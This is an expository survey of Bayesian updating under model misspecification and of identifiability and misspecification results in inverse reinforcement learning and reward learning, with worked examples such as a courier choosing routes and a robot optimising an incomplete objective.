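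In a related experiment that fitted polynomials to a flat line, discarding all the zero points improved the predictions. These points lie exactly on the correct line, but they can do harm because the model uses one noise variance for all the data. A model with many predictors can fit the noise in the other half of the data, which makes the estimated variance small. A small variance then gives a very high likelihood at the zero points, where every error is zero.

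This seems to conflict with a guarantee that holds even when every hypothesis is false. A Bayesian predicts with a mixture of all the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and by this measure the mixture can do only slightly worse than the best hypothesis. For two hypotheses with equal priors, the mixture's total loss is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) more than the better hypothesis's, on any sequence, however long.

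But a mixture can predict better than all its members. An equal mixture of the hypotheses that a coin lands heads with probability 1/4 and 3/4 predicts a fair coin perfectly, though each hypothesis alone predicts it badly. In the regression, uncertainty about the coefficients adds variance wherever the predictors are not zero, so the mixture approximates the changing noise that no single member can represent. The mixture therefore scores well on log-loss even though its individual regression lines are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a code based on the mixture would store the data in fewer bits than one based on the best member.

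Hypercompression is also a warning sign of misspecification. Under the analyst's own prior and model, a lead as large as the one the mixture had over the best single model after about 90 observations has a probability below e⁻³⁰, or less than one in ten trillion.

Grünwald and van Ommen call the result inconsistency, but acknowledge that they have not proved it. In every experiment with finitely many predictors, the posterior would eventually recover. They infer that it would never recover with infinitely many, because recovery took longer as they added predictors, and because Grünwald and Langford had proved such a failure for a more artificial classification problem. They also call their data "evilly chosen", although weaker versions of the effect persisted when they moved the zero points and added some noise to them.

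### Tempered likelihoods

Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Intermediate values make the posterior respond more slowly to the data, so it is less likely to concentrate on models that fit the noise.

The usual theorems can also apply again if η is small enough. For each hypothesis, take the ratio of its likelihood to that of the best hypothesis, raise it to the power η and average over the true distribution. If no average exceeds 1, the tempered posterior is identical to an ordinary posterior in a modified model that contains the truth, and it must converge on the best hypothesis. Learning is slower by a factor of roughly 1/η. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the condition holds for η up to 0.37. For the fair coin it holds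 for no positive η, so this argument does not work when hypotheses tie for best.

The right η depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm tries a grid of values from 1 down to 1/256 and, for each value, predicts each observation from earlier ones. It scores each η by the average log-loss of the individual hypotheses under the posterior, instead of the log-loss of their mixture, so hypercompression doesn't improve the score. Choosing η by the standard Bayesian criterion failed because that criterion scores the mixture. SafeBayes performed far better than standard updating when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. In the polynomial experiment, it chose an η of about 0.4.

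*Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the approach to a family of models that includes logistic regression, and reports gains on real data. Its convergence result requires extreme values to be rare under the true distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen say in the supplementary material to their 2017 paper that tempering cannot handle some misspecification problems.

A single learning rate η also cannot correct every credible set (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). Lowering η widens the posterior for all parameters by about the same factor. In Buja and colleagues' regression on homelessness, the usual variance is about 3.4 times too small for one coefficient and 3 times too large for another, so any η that improves the first makes the second worse.

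### Bagged posteriors

A more recent repair uses the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing new data sets from the observed one with replacement. The analyst computes a posterior for each new data set and averages the posteriors. The average, called the bagged posterior, is wide if the resamples lead to different conclusions.

*Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation that bagging requires by replacing each posterior with a simpler distribution that treats the parameters as independent. Such approximations usually understate uncertainty and lose the correlations between parameters, but the paper proves that averaging over resamples restores the correlations. When each resample is as large as the original data set, the variance of the bagged posterior approaches the sum of the approximate posterior's variance and the sandwich variance, so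 its credible sets are never too small in large samples.

The variance of the bagged posterior may be too large. With n observations, if the true variance of the data is 4 and the model assumes 1, the bagged variance is (1 + 4)/n, while the correct value is 4/n. A 95% credible interval then covers the mean about 97% of the time. If the model is correct, the bagged variance is twice the correct value. Fan and colleagues give a formula for the resample size that removes the excess. In the first example, each resample would be 1.25 times as large as the original data set.

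The fair coin shows how the two repairs differ. The table gives the support for 3/4 when heads lead by a typical amount.

| | 100 flips, heads ahead by 8 | 10,000 flips, heads ahead by 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 99.98% | about 10³⁸ to 1 |
| Tempered, η = 1/4 | 90% | about 3.5 billion to 1 |
| Bagged | 79% | 79% |

A fixed learning rate only delays the false certainty, whereas bagging prevents it at any sample size. If one hypothesis's lead could easily have been reversed in a new sample, it is reversed in many of the resamples. But bagging only corrects the stated uncertainty about the best approximation and doesn't improve the approximation itself. For a fair coin, the bagged posterior still splits its probability between two false hypotheses and predicts heads with probability 64%. In the smooth models that Fan and colleagues study, the bagged posterior centres on the same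 pseudo-true parameter as the posterior without bagging.

### When the agent's actions generate the data

So far the analyst's beliefs have had no effect on the data. But an agent that acts on its beliefs influences what it observes next, and under misspecification those observations affect which hypothesis fits best. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines the steady states of this feedback loop. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given her beliefs, and she gives weight only to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, given the data that the players' strategies produce. If every player's model is correct, familiar concepts such as Nash equilibrium are special cases.

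The straight line fitted to a reward of x² gives a one-player example if the data now come from wherever the agent aims. Suppose the agent can aim for any position from −1 to 2 and lands at a random point within 0.1 of it. If it aims for −1, the best-fitting line has a slope of −2, so the lowest position, −1, looks best. If it aims for 2, the slope is 4, so 2 looks best. Both choices are equilibria, but aiming for 2 earns about four times as much as aiming for −1.

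The agent at −1 sees almost no error because its line fits the nearby data closely. The line predicts a reward of −5 at position 2, where the true reward is 4, but the agent never goes there. The trap comes from the misspecified model as well as the lack of exploration, since an agent that allowed for a curve would learn the whole function from data near −1 and move to 2.

Reward learning can contain the same loop when developers train a language model on a fitted reward and then collect new comparisons of its responses. The new data come from the region where the old reward was high, and the next reward model may fit them well for that reason.

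### What the probabilities mean

After 100 flips of the fair coin, the analyst reports a probability of 99.98% that heads has probability 3/4. If she knows that both hypotheses are false, this can't be her degree of belief that the 3/4 hypothesis is true. She could call it the probability of the 3/4 hypothesis assuming that one of the two is true, but that assumption is false.

Jewson reviews a justification for Bayesian updating that does not require any hypothesis to be true. The posterior is the distribution over hypotheses that minimises the sum of the expected log-loss on the data and the KL divergence from the prior, so it is a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to earlier judgements. Conveniently, updating on the data in two batches gives the same answer as updating on all of them at once. Together with the log-loss guarantee, this justification makes a reasonable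 case for using a posterior even when nobody believes the model.

However, the posterior probabilities lose their ordinary meaning. Once the model is false, nothing fixes the weight of the first term relative to the second. Doubling that weight changes the odds in the coin example from 6,500:1 to 43 million:1, while the favoured hypothesis stays the same. Log-loss is also a questionable measure of fit, because it penalises improbable observations so heavily. Under a normal model with variance 1, an observation ten units from the mean adds 50 more to the loss than one at the mean, so a single recording error can move the whole posterior. Other loss functions limit this influence, but under misspecification they also change which hypothesis counts as best.

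Gelman and Shalizi instead separate the scientist from an imaginary Bayesian agent that is certain some hypothesis in the class is exactly true. The scientist uses the agent's calculations without sharing its certainty, and treats the prior as a way to stabilise estimates. She then checks the fitted model by simulating data from it and comparing them with the real data. In the coin example, a model with nearly all its probability on 3/4 would produce about 75 heads in 100 flips, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The actual 54 heads are almost five standard deviations too few, so the model fails the check despite odds of 6,500 to 1 in favour of 3/4.

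Their example comes from American elections. They first modelled how income affects voting with a separate baseline for each state but the same income effect everywhere. Plots of the data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They improved the model by checking its fit to the data, and never computed the probability that any of their models was true.

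Model checking can reject a model before anyone has a better one. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics around 1900, when several anomalies showed that Newtonian mechanics had serious problems before relativity and quantum mechanics existed. They doubt that a Bayesian could get this benefit by adding a hypothesis called "none of the above", because that hypothesis would need a likelihood. Nobody knows how probable the data are under theories that nobody has thought of, and the choice of likelihood would strongly affect the posterior.

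But a check can detect only the kinds of error it tests for. A test of whether successive coin flips are correlated would pass the model that predicts 75% heads. Statisticians also disagree about whether checks based on the posterior have enough power, since these checks use the same data to fit the model and to test it. The method also relies on a person to notice a strange pattern and invent a new model. Robots that lower confidence in their own model when no hypothesis fits can automate part of the noticing, but not the invention.

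In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that an agent inside the world it models generally cannot satisfy realizability, the assumption that the truth is among its hypotheses. The world contains the agent and is larger than it, so the agent cannot hold a complete and exact description of the world. Other agents make this harder, because each may need to model the others' models of itself. The argument is strongest against the proposal to use a bigger hypothesis class. A theoretical agent that considers every computable world achieves realizability only with unlimited computation, which puts the agent itself outside the class of worlds it can describe.

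How much this matters in practice is less clear. An agent needs only a hypothesis that is accurate about what it cares about, and the log-loss guarantee holds whether or not any hypothesis is true. The regression experiment weakens that reassurance, since the class contained the correct line and a false assumption about noise was enough to make the posterior favor other hypotheses over it. Still, Demski and Garrabrant mainly identify a problem, and do not offer a replacement for Bayesian updating or estimate how often its failures would be serious.

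Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which she and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is an attempt to replace ordinary Bayesian updating. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify that every second coin flip lands heads and leave the other flips unspecified. An agent could learn this regularity and benefit from it without a correct model of the other flips.

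For the fair coin, the cautious agent could use the set of all probabilities of heads from 1/4 to 3/4. If a ticket pays 1 when the next flip is heads, the ordinary Bayesian who is nearly certain of 3/4 would pay up to 0.75 for it, though it is worth 0.50. The cautious agent would pay at most 0.25 for that ticket or for a matching one on tails, but up to 1 for both together, because one of them must win. It never pays more than the tickets are worth, as long as the set contains the true probability.

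That condition is a weaker form of realizability, and it can still fail. If the coin lands heads 10% of the time, the agent overpays for heads. Widening the set protects against this but makes the agent more cautious. Even with the set above, it refuses a heads ticket at 0.30 that would earn 0.20 on average, and an agent that considered every probability from 0 to 1 would pay nothing for either ticket alone. The theory also has a problem specific to reward learning. The agent's update rule takes account of the utility it would have received in outcomes that did not occur, so that its later choices stay consistent with its earlier plans. The agent therefore can't update its beliefs without a utility function, which is what a reward learner is trying to find.

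## Proofs of what behaviour and comparisons can identify

Even with a correct model and unlimited data, part of the reward can remain unknown. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much remains unknown for several kinds of behaviour and comparison by finding every change to a reward function that leaves the data the same.

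These proofs use the standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process. At each step the person is in some state s and takes an action a, and fixed probabilities determine the next state s′. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on all three. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

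### Shaping, redistribution and scaling

A courier can travel from a depot to a customer over a bridge or through a tunnel. Each route takes two steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 5 on the bridge and 0 elsewhere, the courier gains 4.5 for stepping onto the bridge and loses 5 for stepping off it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the gain. On any path, shaping changes the total discounted reward by −Φ of the starting state, and the person's choices cannot affect where the path starts.

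Redistribution over next states changes individual rewards but preserves the average for each action. Suppose the tunnel is jammed half the time, and the courier's reward for entering it is 2 either way. A reward of −10 for a clear tunnel and 14 for a jammed one has the same average and leads to the same choices, although it implies that the courier prefers a jammed tunnel. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

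Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling all rewards does not change which policy is better, but it can change how reliably a noisy person chooses it. With β = 1, doubling a difference of 1 raises her chance of choosing the better option from 73% to 88%.

### What behaviour leaves open

In the Boltzmann-rational model of sequential choice, a person values each action as if she will act optimally afterwards. In the maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) model, she maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so her action values account for her later randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove that either kind of behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, and also determines its scale if the learner knows β.

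Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula that shows where the ambiguity comes from. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, MCE behaviour π satisfies

R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(s′)],

where v(s) is the value of being in state s. Behaviour reveals π but not v, and they prove that every choice of v gives a reward function that produces exactly the same behaviour. An action may be attractive because it pays now or because it leads somewhere good, and choices in one environment do not separate the two. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

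Optimal behaviour reveals less, because even a learner who sees every optimal action in every state finds out only which actions are best. If three actions have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the optimal choice is the same as for rewards of 3, 0 and 2. In general, a reward function fits if some function ψ makes the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) equal to ψ(s) for the optimal actions and smaller, by any amount, for all the others. Shaping, redistribution and scaling preserve this condition, and so do many other changes.

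### What comparisons add

Suppose people compare fragments of behaviour of any length, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to each fragment's total reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Comparisons between two responses leave an additive constant undetermined, but comparisons between fragments of different lengths fix it. For example, an empty fragment earns 0, so a single step that beats it in 73% of comparisons has a reward of 1. If people compare only complete trajectories, their choices do not reveal reward shaping whose potential is the same at every starting state.

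Judges who never make mistakes would provide less information than noisy ones. Suppose a robot can fetch nothing, tea or coffee, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order, which fits rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 just as well. Suppose the robot must then choose between a certain tea and a machine that delivers coffee half the time and otherwise nothing. If coffee is worth 3, the machine is worth 1.5 and is better than tea. If coffee is worth 1.5, the machine is worth only 0.75 and tea is better. The right choice therefore depends on coffee's reward, which the comparisons don't reveal. Noisy judges reveal it because they make more mistakes when two options are close in reward. Error-free judges could also reveal it, up to scale, if they compared gambles.

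| Data | What remains open | Do all candidates rank policies correctly in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions | Shaping, redistribution, scaling and how bad the other actions are | No, but they agree on the optimal policies |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE behaviour | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
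| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least scaling, and in some environments any change that preserves the order of rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |

The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on knowing the form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the Boltzmann form. If judges made mistakes equally often on easy and hard pairs, the frequencies would again reveal only the order.

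### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The ambiguity that Boltzmann-rational and MCE behaviour leave about the reward is therefore harmless if developers use the learned reward in the environment where they learned it, with the same discount factor. Optimising any candidate reward produces a policy that is optimal for the true reward. If the optimisation stops early, the candidate still ranks the policies found so far correctly.

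Optimal demonstrations do not provide that second guarantee, except in trivial environments. In the example with three actions, a learner that infers rewards of 3, 0 and 2 would choose the third action if the first were unavailable, even though the third action's true reward is 0.

A change in the environment removes both guarantees. If the tunnel is jammed 10% of the time instead of half the time, the reward that gives −10 for a clear tunnel and 14 for a jammed one values entering at −7.6 on average, although the true value is still 2. Shaping causes the same problem when the discount factor changes. An agent with γ = 0.5 values the bonus of 4.5 and the later loss of 5 at 4.5 − 2.5 = 2, so it will make a detour to cross the bridge.

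Even a tiny change can be enough, because the data don't limit Φ. With Φ = 5,000 on the bridge, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.91 makes crossing look 50 points worse. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any true reward and any change in the transition probabilities, some of the rewards that fit the behaviour are as far apart as two rewards can be after the change. The same holds for any change in the discount factor if actions affect what happens next. They measure distance by how differently two rewards rank policies.

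These are worst cases, and a learner that prefers small rewards would be unlikely to choose a Φ of 5,000. But that preference is a further assumption about the true reward, and the observed behaviour does not support it. The problem also affects one of the main reasons for learning a reward, which is to predict how people will respond to changed conditions. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a model that only reproduces past behaviour cannot predict the effects of a new policy. Predicting how couriers will respond to a new road requires the part of the reward that their behaviour on the old roads does not determine.

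### Learning from a second environment

Data from a second environment can remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose the courier is indifferent between the two routes, and the learner wants to rule out the false reward that gives 4.5 for stepping onto the bridge and −5 for leaving it. A second courier has the same true reward but a discount factor of 0.5. Under the false reward, she would gain 2 by crossing the bridge and, with β = 1, would choose it 88% of the time. She actually chooses it half the time, so the learner can reject the false reward.

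Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two MCE agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's behaviour determines the reward only up to a family of shaping terms. If the two families share only constants, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for two and three environments and confirms that demonstrations alone can never determine the constant.

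The environments must also differ enough for the method to work with finite data. If the second courier's discount factor is 0.91, the false reward predicts that she takes the bridge 48.75% of the time instead of 50%, and detecting the difference would take several thousand trips. Cao and colleagues likewise note that small errors can greatly change the solution to the linear equations that combine the two policies. The assumption of a shared reward may be even harder to satisfy, since two people who differ in patience may well want different things.

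One person's behaviour can also sometimes identify the reward if she faces a known deadline. If her reward doesn't change over time, she may still act differently with two steps left than with ten, and these differences can identify the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that this requires sufficiently varied actions and fails if the environment moves through its states in a fixed cycle.

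### Richer classes and weaker conclusions

Without a second environment, the learner can reduce the ambiguity by considering fewer reward functions. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward that depends on the state and action consists of 40 numbers. MCE behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state sum to one, so ten degrees of freedom remain. Rewards that depend on the state and action can also reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so an MCE model that uses them can never fail a check of fit, even if the person is nothing like an MCE agent.

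If the reward depends only on the state, it consists of 10 numbers, and the 30 observed ones may be more than enough to determine it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition on the transition probabilities under which only a constant remains unknown. The courier's environment does not meet this condition. Every trip passes through the depot and then either the bridge or the tunnel, so raising the depot's reward by 0.9 and lowering the bridge's and the tunnel's by 1 does not change her choices.

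The smaller class also excludes far more policies. State-only rewards can produce at most a nine-dimensional family in a 30-dimensional policy space, so most policies have no exact explanation within the class. Even a state-only reward that fits the behaviour perfectly can be wrong. Suppose the courier must pay a toll worth 1 when she leaves the depot for the bridge, and is otherwise indifferent. With β = 1 she takes the bridge 27% of the time. A state-only reward cannot represent the toll, but it can produce the same behaviour by making the bridge worth −1.11, which is −1 after discounting. At a warehouse with a toll-free road to the same bridge, this reward again predicts 27%, but she would actually take the bridge 50% of the time.

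If the learner observes both places equally often, no state-only reward fits, and the best one predicts 38% at each. The larger class fits both figures, but they don't show how much of the courier's reluctance at the depot comes from the toll and how much from what follows it. More data could settle this for the larger class but could not correct the smaller one, which excludes the true reward.

Skalse and Abate confirm that restricting the reward class never increases the ambiguity and can remove some of the failures under changed conditions. This benefit depends on the true reward lying inside the restricted class, and it may be impossible to tell from the original data whether it does. A convention that selects one reward from the equivalent set has a similar weakness. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes such conventions,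 including taking the logarithm of the policy as the reward. They yield a single, precisely estimated function, but part of that precision comes from the convention itself. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods amount to assuming that the person ignores the future.

### Unknown rewards and unknown irrationality

So far the learner has known how the person turns rewards into behaviour. A richer model class would let that process vary too, since people forget, misjudge and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a learner that assumes almost nothing about this process. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies. The learner knows the person's whole policy and looks for a reward function and planner that together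 produce it.

Every reward function is then possible. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, for example one that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Suppose the courier takes a slow route because she misremembers the map. Besides this ordinary explanation, at least three degenerate ones fit everything she does:

- She is fully rational, and her reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else.
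- She is fully anti-rational. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the worst action.
- She has no preferences, and her planner simply contains her habits.

Observing her on more tasks does not help, because each explanation can also account for the new behaviour. A robot that serves her could therefore serve her very badly. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible. For example, if the robot must go left or right and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst shortfall is 2, and even a robot that tosses a coin risks an expected shortfall of 1.

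The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a planner and a reward. Given a program for any pair that fits, one extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, produces the policy. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Each degenerate pair takes only a few more instructions to build from the policy, so its complexity is close to the minimum. For example, if the simplest pair takes a million bits and all the extra instructions together take 500, every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,500 bits.

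The same argument applies to the opposite of the true reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little code, so simplicity gives no good reason to think the courier wants to arrive rather than to avoid arriving.

The theorem measures program length, which depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that an artificial language could give the right answer the shortest code, and they assume a language in which the basic operations are short. Hypotheses whose lengths are "close" can also differ greatly in probability, because a simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit, so a difference of 20 bits is a factor of about a million. The theorem does not guarantee that such a difference would favour the right answer.

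They also argue, without proving it, that a reasonable account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is, including how much more irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. However, the shortest program for human behaviour might generate that behaviour by planning imperfectly towards goals. The reasonable account could then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity would still not select it over them.

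### Are modest assumptions enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People regularly infer each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that, given a few of them, the rest could be inferred from data.

Some modest assumptions already exclude the degenerate explanations. Few people would dispute that the courier has preferences, chooses better options more often than worse ones, and sometimes makes mistakes. For a single choice, these assumptions are nearly enough to identify her preference. If she takes the bridge 73% of the time, she prefers it, and only the strength of her preference is unknown.

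Systematic mistakes are harder for the learner to handle. Suppose she takes the tunnel 73% of the time because she wrongly believes it is rarely jammed. The same modest assumptions now imply that she prefers a route that is usually slower. To avoid this error, the learner needs an assumption about her beliefs, or about how people feel about traffic jams. It could ask her, but her answer is also behaviour, and taking it as sincere is another assumption.

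*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in economics, where behaviour alone cannot identify the discount factor, the reward and the person's beliefs all at once. Economists can make progress when they know one of the three. In tennis, for example, they can treat winning the game as the server's reward and infer the server's beliefs. Experiments that try to learn people's biases from data rely on similar assumptions.

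The reply therefore succeeds against the degenerate explanations, but modest assumptions are unlikely to be enough when people have many biases. Each systematic bias may need its own assumption, and if one of these is false, the learner can interpret a mistake as a preference and still fit the behaviour equally well.

### Reporting a set of rewards

The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, in which a researcher reports every answer compatible with the data and the assumptions she is prepared to defend, instead of adding assumptions until only one answer remains. Suppose 80% of people answer a survey and 60% of them say yes. If the researcher assumes nothing about the other 20%, the share of the whole population who would say yes is between 48% and 68%. Reporting the usual single figure of 60% requires assuming that people who did not answer would say yes at the same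 rate as those who did. Skalse and colleagues follow Manski in describing the whole set of possible rewards rather than selecting one.

For the courier at the depot, the data determine only that the toll and the discounted value of being on the bridge add up to −1. If the learner assumes that being on the bridge is worth between −0.5 and 0.5, the effect of the toll lies between −1.45 and −0.55. The learner then predicts that the courier will choose the bridge between 39% and 61% of the time at the toll-free warehouse. This range contains the true 50%, but the learner needs observations from the warehouse to narrow it. Without the assumption, the range would be 0% to 100%.

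A set of reward functions is most useful when the same action is best under all of them, as it is for MCE behaviour in an unchanged environment. When the best action differs, a developer still needs a rule for choosing, such as maximising the worst case. With no assumptions about rationality, the set contains every reward function, so it gives no guidance. The set's bounds also depend on the assumed behavioural model. If the courier's β is 2 instead of 1, the true sum at the depot is −0.5, and every reward in the reported set is wrong.

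## Proofs of how model errors distort the inferred reward

Nobody has an exact model of how people choose or a complete list of what they care about, so reward learning can be reliable only if a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward. Whether it does depends on which part of the model is wrong and how we measure the error in the reward. The main theorems reach different conclusions partly because they use different measures of this error.

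### A reward class that lacks a feature

Suppose a person's true reward for an answer is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is how clear the answer is and x₂ is how accurate it is. Both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so clear answers are usually accurate. The reward class contains only multiples of x₁. If the learner fits the true rewards by least squares, the coefficient is

Cov(x₁ + x₂, x₁) / Var(x₁) = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

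The true coefficient on clarity (x₁) is 1. The extra 0.8 in the fitted coefficient comes from accuracy, an omitted feature that is positively correlated with clarity. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The fit still looks excellent because 1.8x₁ explains 90% of the variation in the true reward.

An edit that raises clarity by 1 and lowers accuracy by 2 increases the fitted reward by 1.8 but reduces the true reward by 1. The data contain almost no answers that would reveal this. If the features are normally distributed, fewer than two in a million answers with x₁ = 1 have x₂ as low as −2. But a developer who optimises the fitted reward has no reason to stay near typical answers, and ten such edits would raise the fitted reward by 18 while lowering the true reward by 10.

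The size of the error depends on the correlation, and even the sign of the coefficient can be wrong. If the true reward were x₁ + 2x₂ and the correlation were −0.8, the coefficient on x₁ would be 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the learner would conclude that the person dislikes clarity. Learning from comparisons has the same problem. In the original example, a Bradley–Terry fit to pairs of answers gives a coefficient of roughly 1.6, a little below 1.8 because the missing feature also makes the person's choices look noisier.

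### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that optimises an incomplete objective. The person's utility depends on L attributes of the world, the objective omits some of them, and resources are limited. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective indefinitely leads to arbitrarily low utility.

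Such conditions have to rule out cases like the following. Suppose a robot divides ten units of a resource between x₁ and x₂, the person's utility is ln x₁ + ln x₂, and the robot's objective is x₁ alone. If the robot starts from x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 8, utility first rises from 2.77 to 3.22 as the split reaches 5 and 5. Utility then falls to 2.20 when x₁ is 9, about 0 when it is 9.9 and −2.30 when it is 9.99, and it keeps falling without limit as x₁ approaches 10.

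If utility is √x₁ + √x₂ instead, the robot ends with a utility of 3.16, while the best split gives 4.47. The loss is limited because running out of x₂ is no longer infinitely bad. A reviewer summarizes the theorem similarly in NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), writing roughly that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad.

Better estimation does not help here, because the robot makes the same choice whether its objective is x₁ or 1.8x₁. The only remedies lie outside the reward class. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility can be higher if the objective may refer to the full state of the world, or if the person can update it over time. In the example, a person who checks when x₁ reaches 6 could switch the objective to x₂. This works only if the robot moves slowly enough, since a robot that takes x₁ from 2 to 9.99 between two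 checks causes the harm before the person can switch the objective.

According to the NeurIPS meta-review, some reviewers doubted that the results apply to current real-world settings and found the conditions hard to interpret. The doubt about applicability seems fair, because real optimisers eventually stop, and the example shows that stopping early can leave the person better off than before. The theorem describes where continued optimisation leads but does not estimate how soon the harm begins.

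### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A wrong behavioural model can mislead the learner even when the true reward is in the class. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, write f for the behavioural model that the learner assumes and g for the process that actually turns the person's reward into behaviour. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and infers some reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

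- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. The inferred reward is therefore always within ε of the true one.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
- Any policy that g can produce, f can produce too, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
- f and g are not the same.

The second condition excludes cases where two very different rewards produce the same behaviour under f, and the learner avoids confusing them only because g never produces that behaviour.

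The definition needs a measure of distance, and the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is a poor one. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it a long way without changing which policies are better. Conversely, a tiny reward and its exact opposite are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore use a STARC distance, which ignores every difference that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It takes three steps:

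1. Among all the rewards that differ from R only by potential shaping and redistribution, find the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Call it c(R).
2. Divide c(R) by its length to get s(R), which removes differences of scale. If c(R) is zero, leave it as it is.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the results:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between s(R₁) and s(R₂). By Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, though they describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. The distance is also 0.5 between a reward under which all policies are equally good and any reward under which they are not.

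For a single choice between three options, the first step just subtracts the average. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 become 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and rewards of 3, 0 and 2 become 1.33, −1.67 and 0.33. The distance between the two rewards is 0.65, although both make the first option best. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour can't tell them apart, so it violates the second condition for any ε below 0.65. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in the most trivial environment, the optimality model is not ε-robust to any misspecification once ε is small enough.

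The STARC distance between the true and learned rewards limits how much true reward a developer can lose by replacing one policy with another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. In a given environment, this loss, as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For the worst such replacement, it is also at least another positive constant times the distance, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small.

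### Which errors are tolerable

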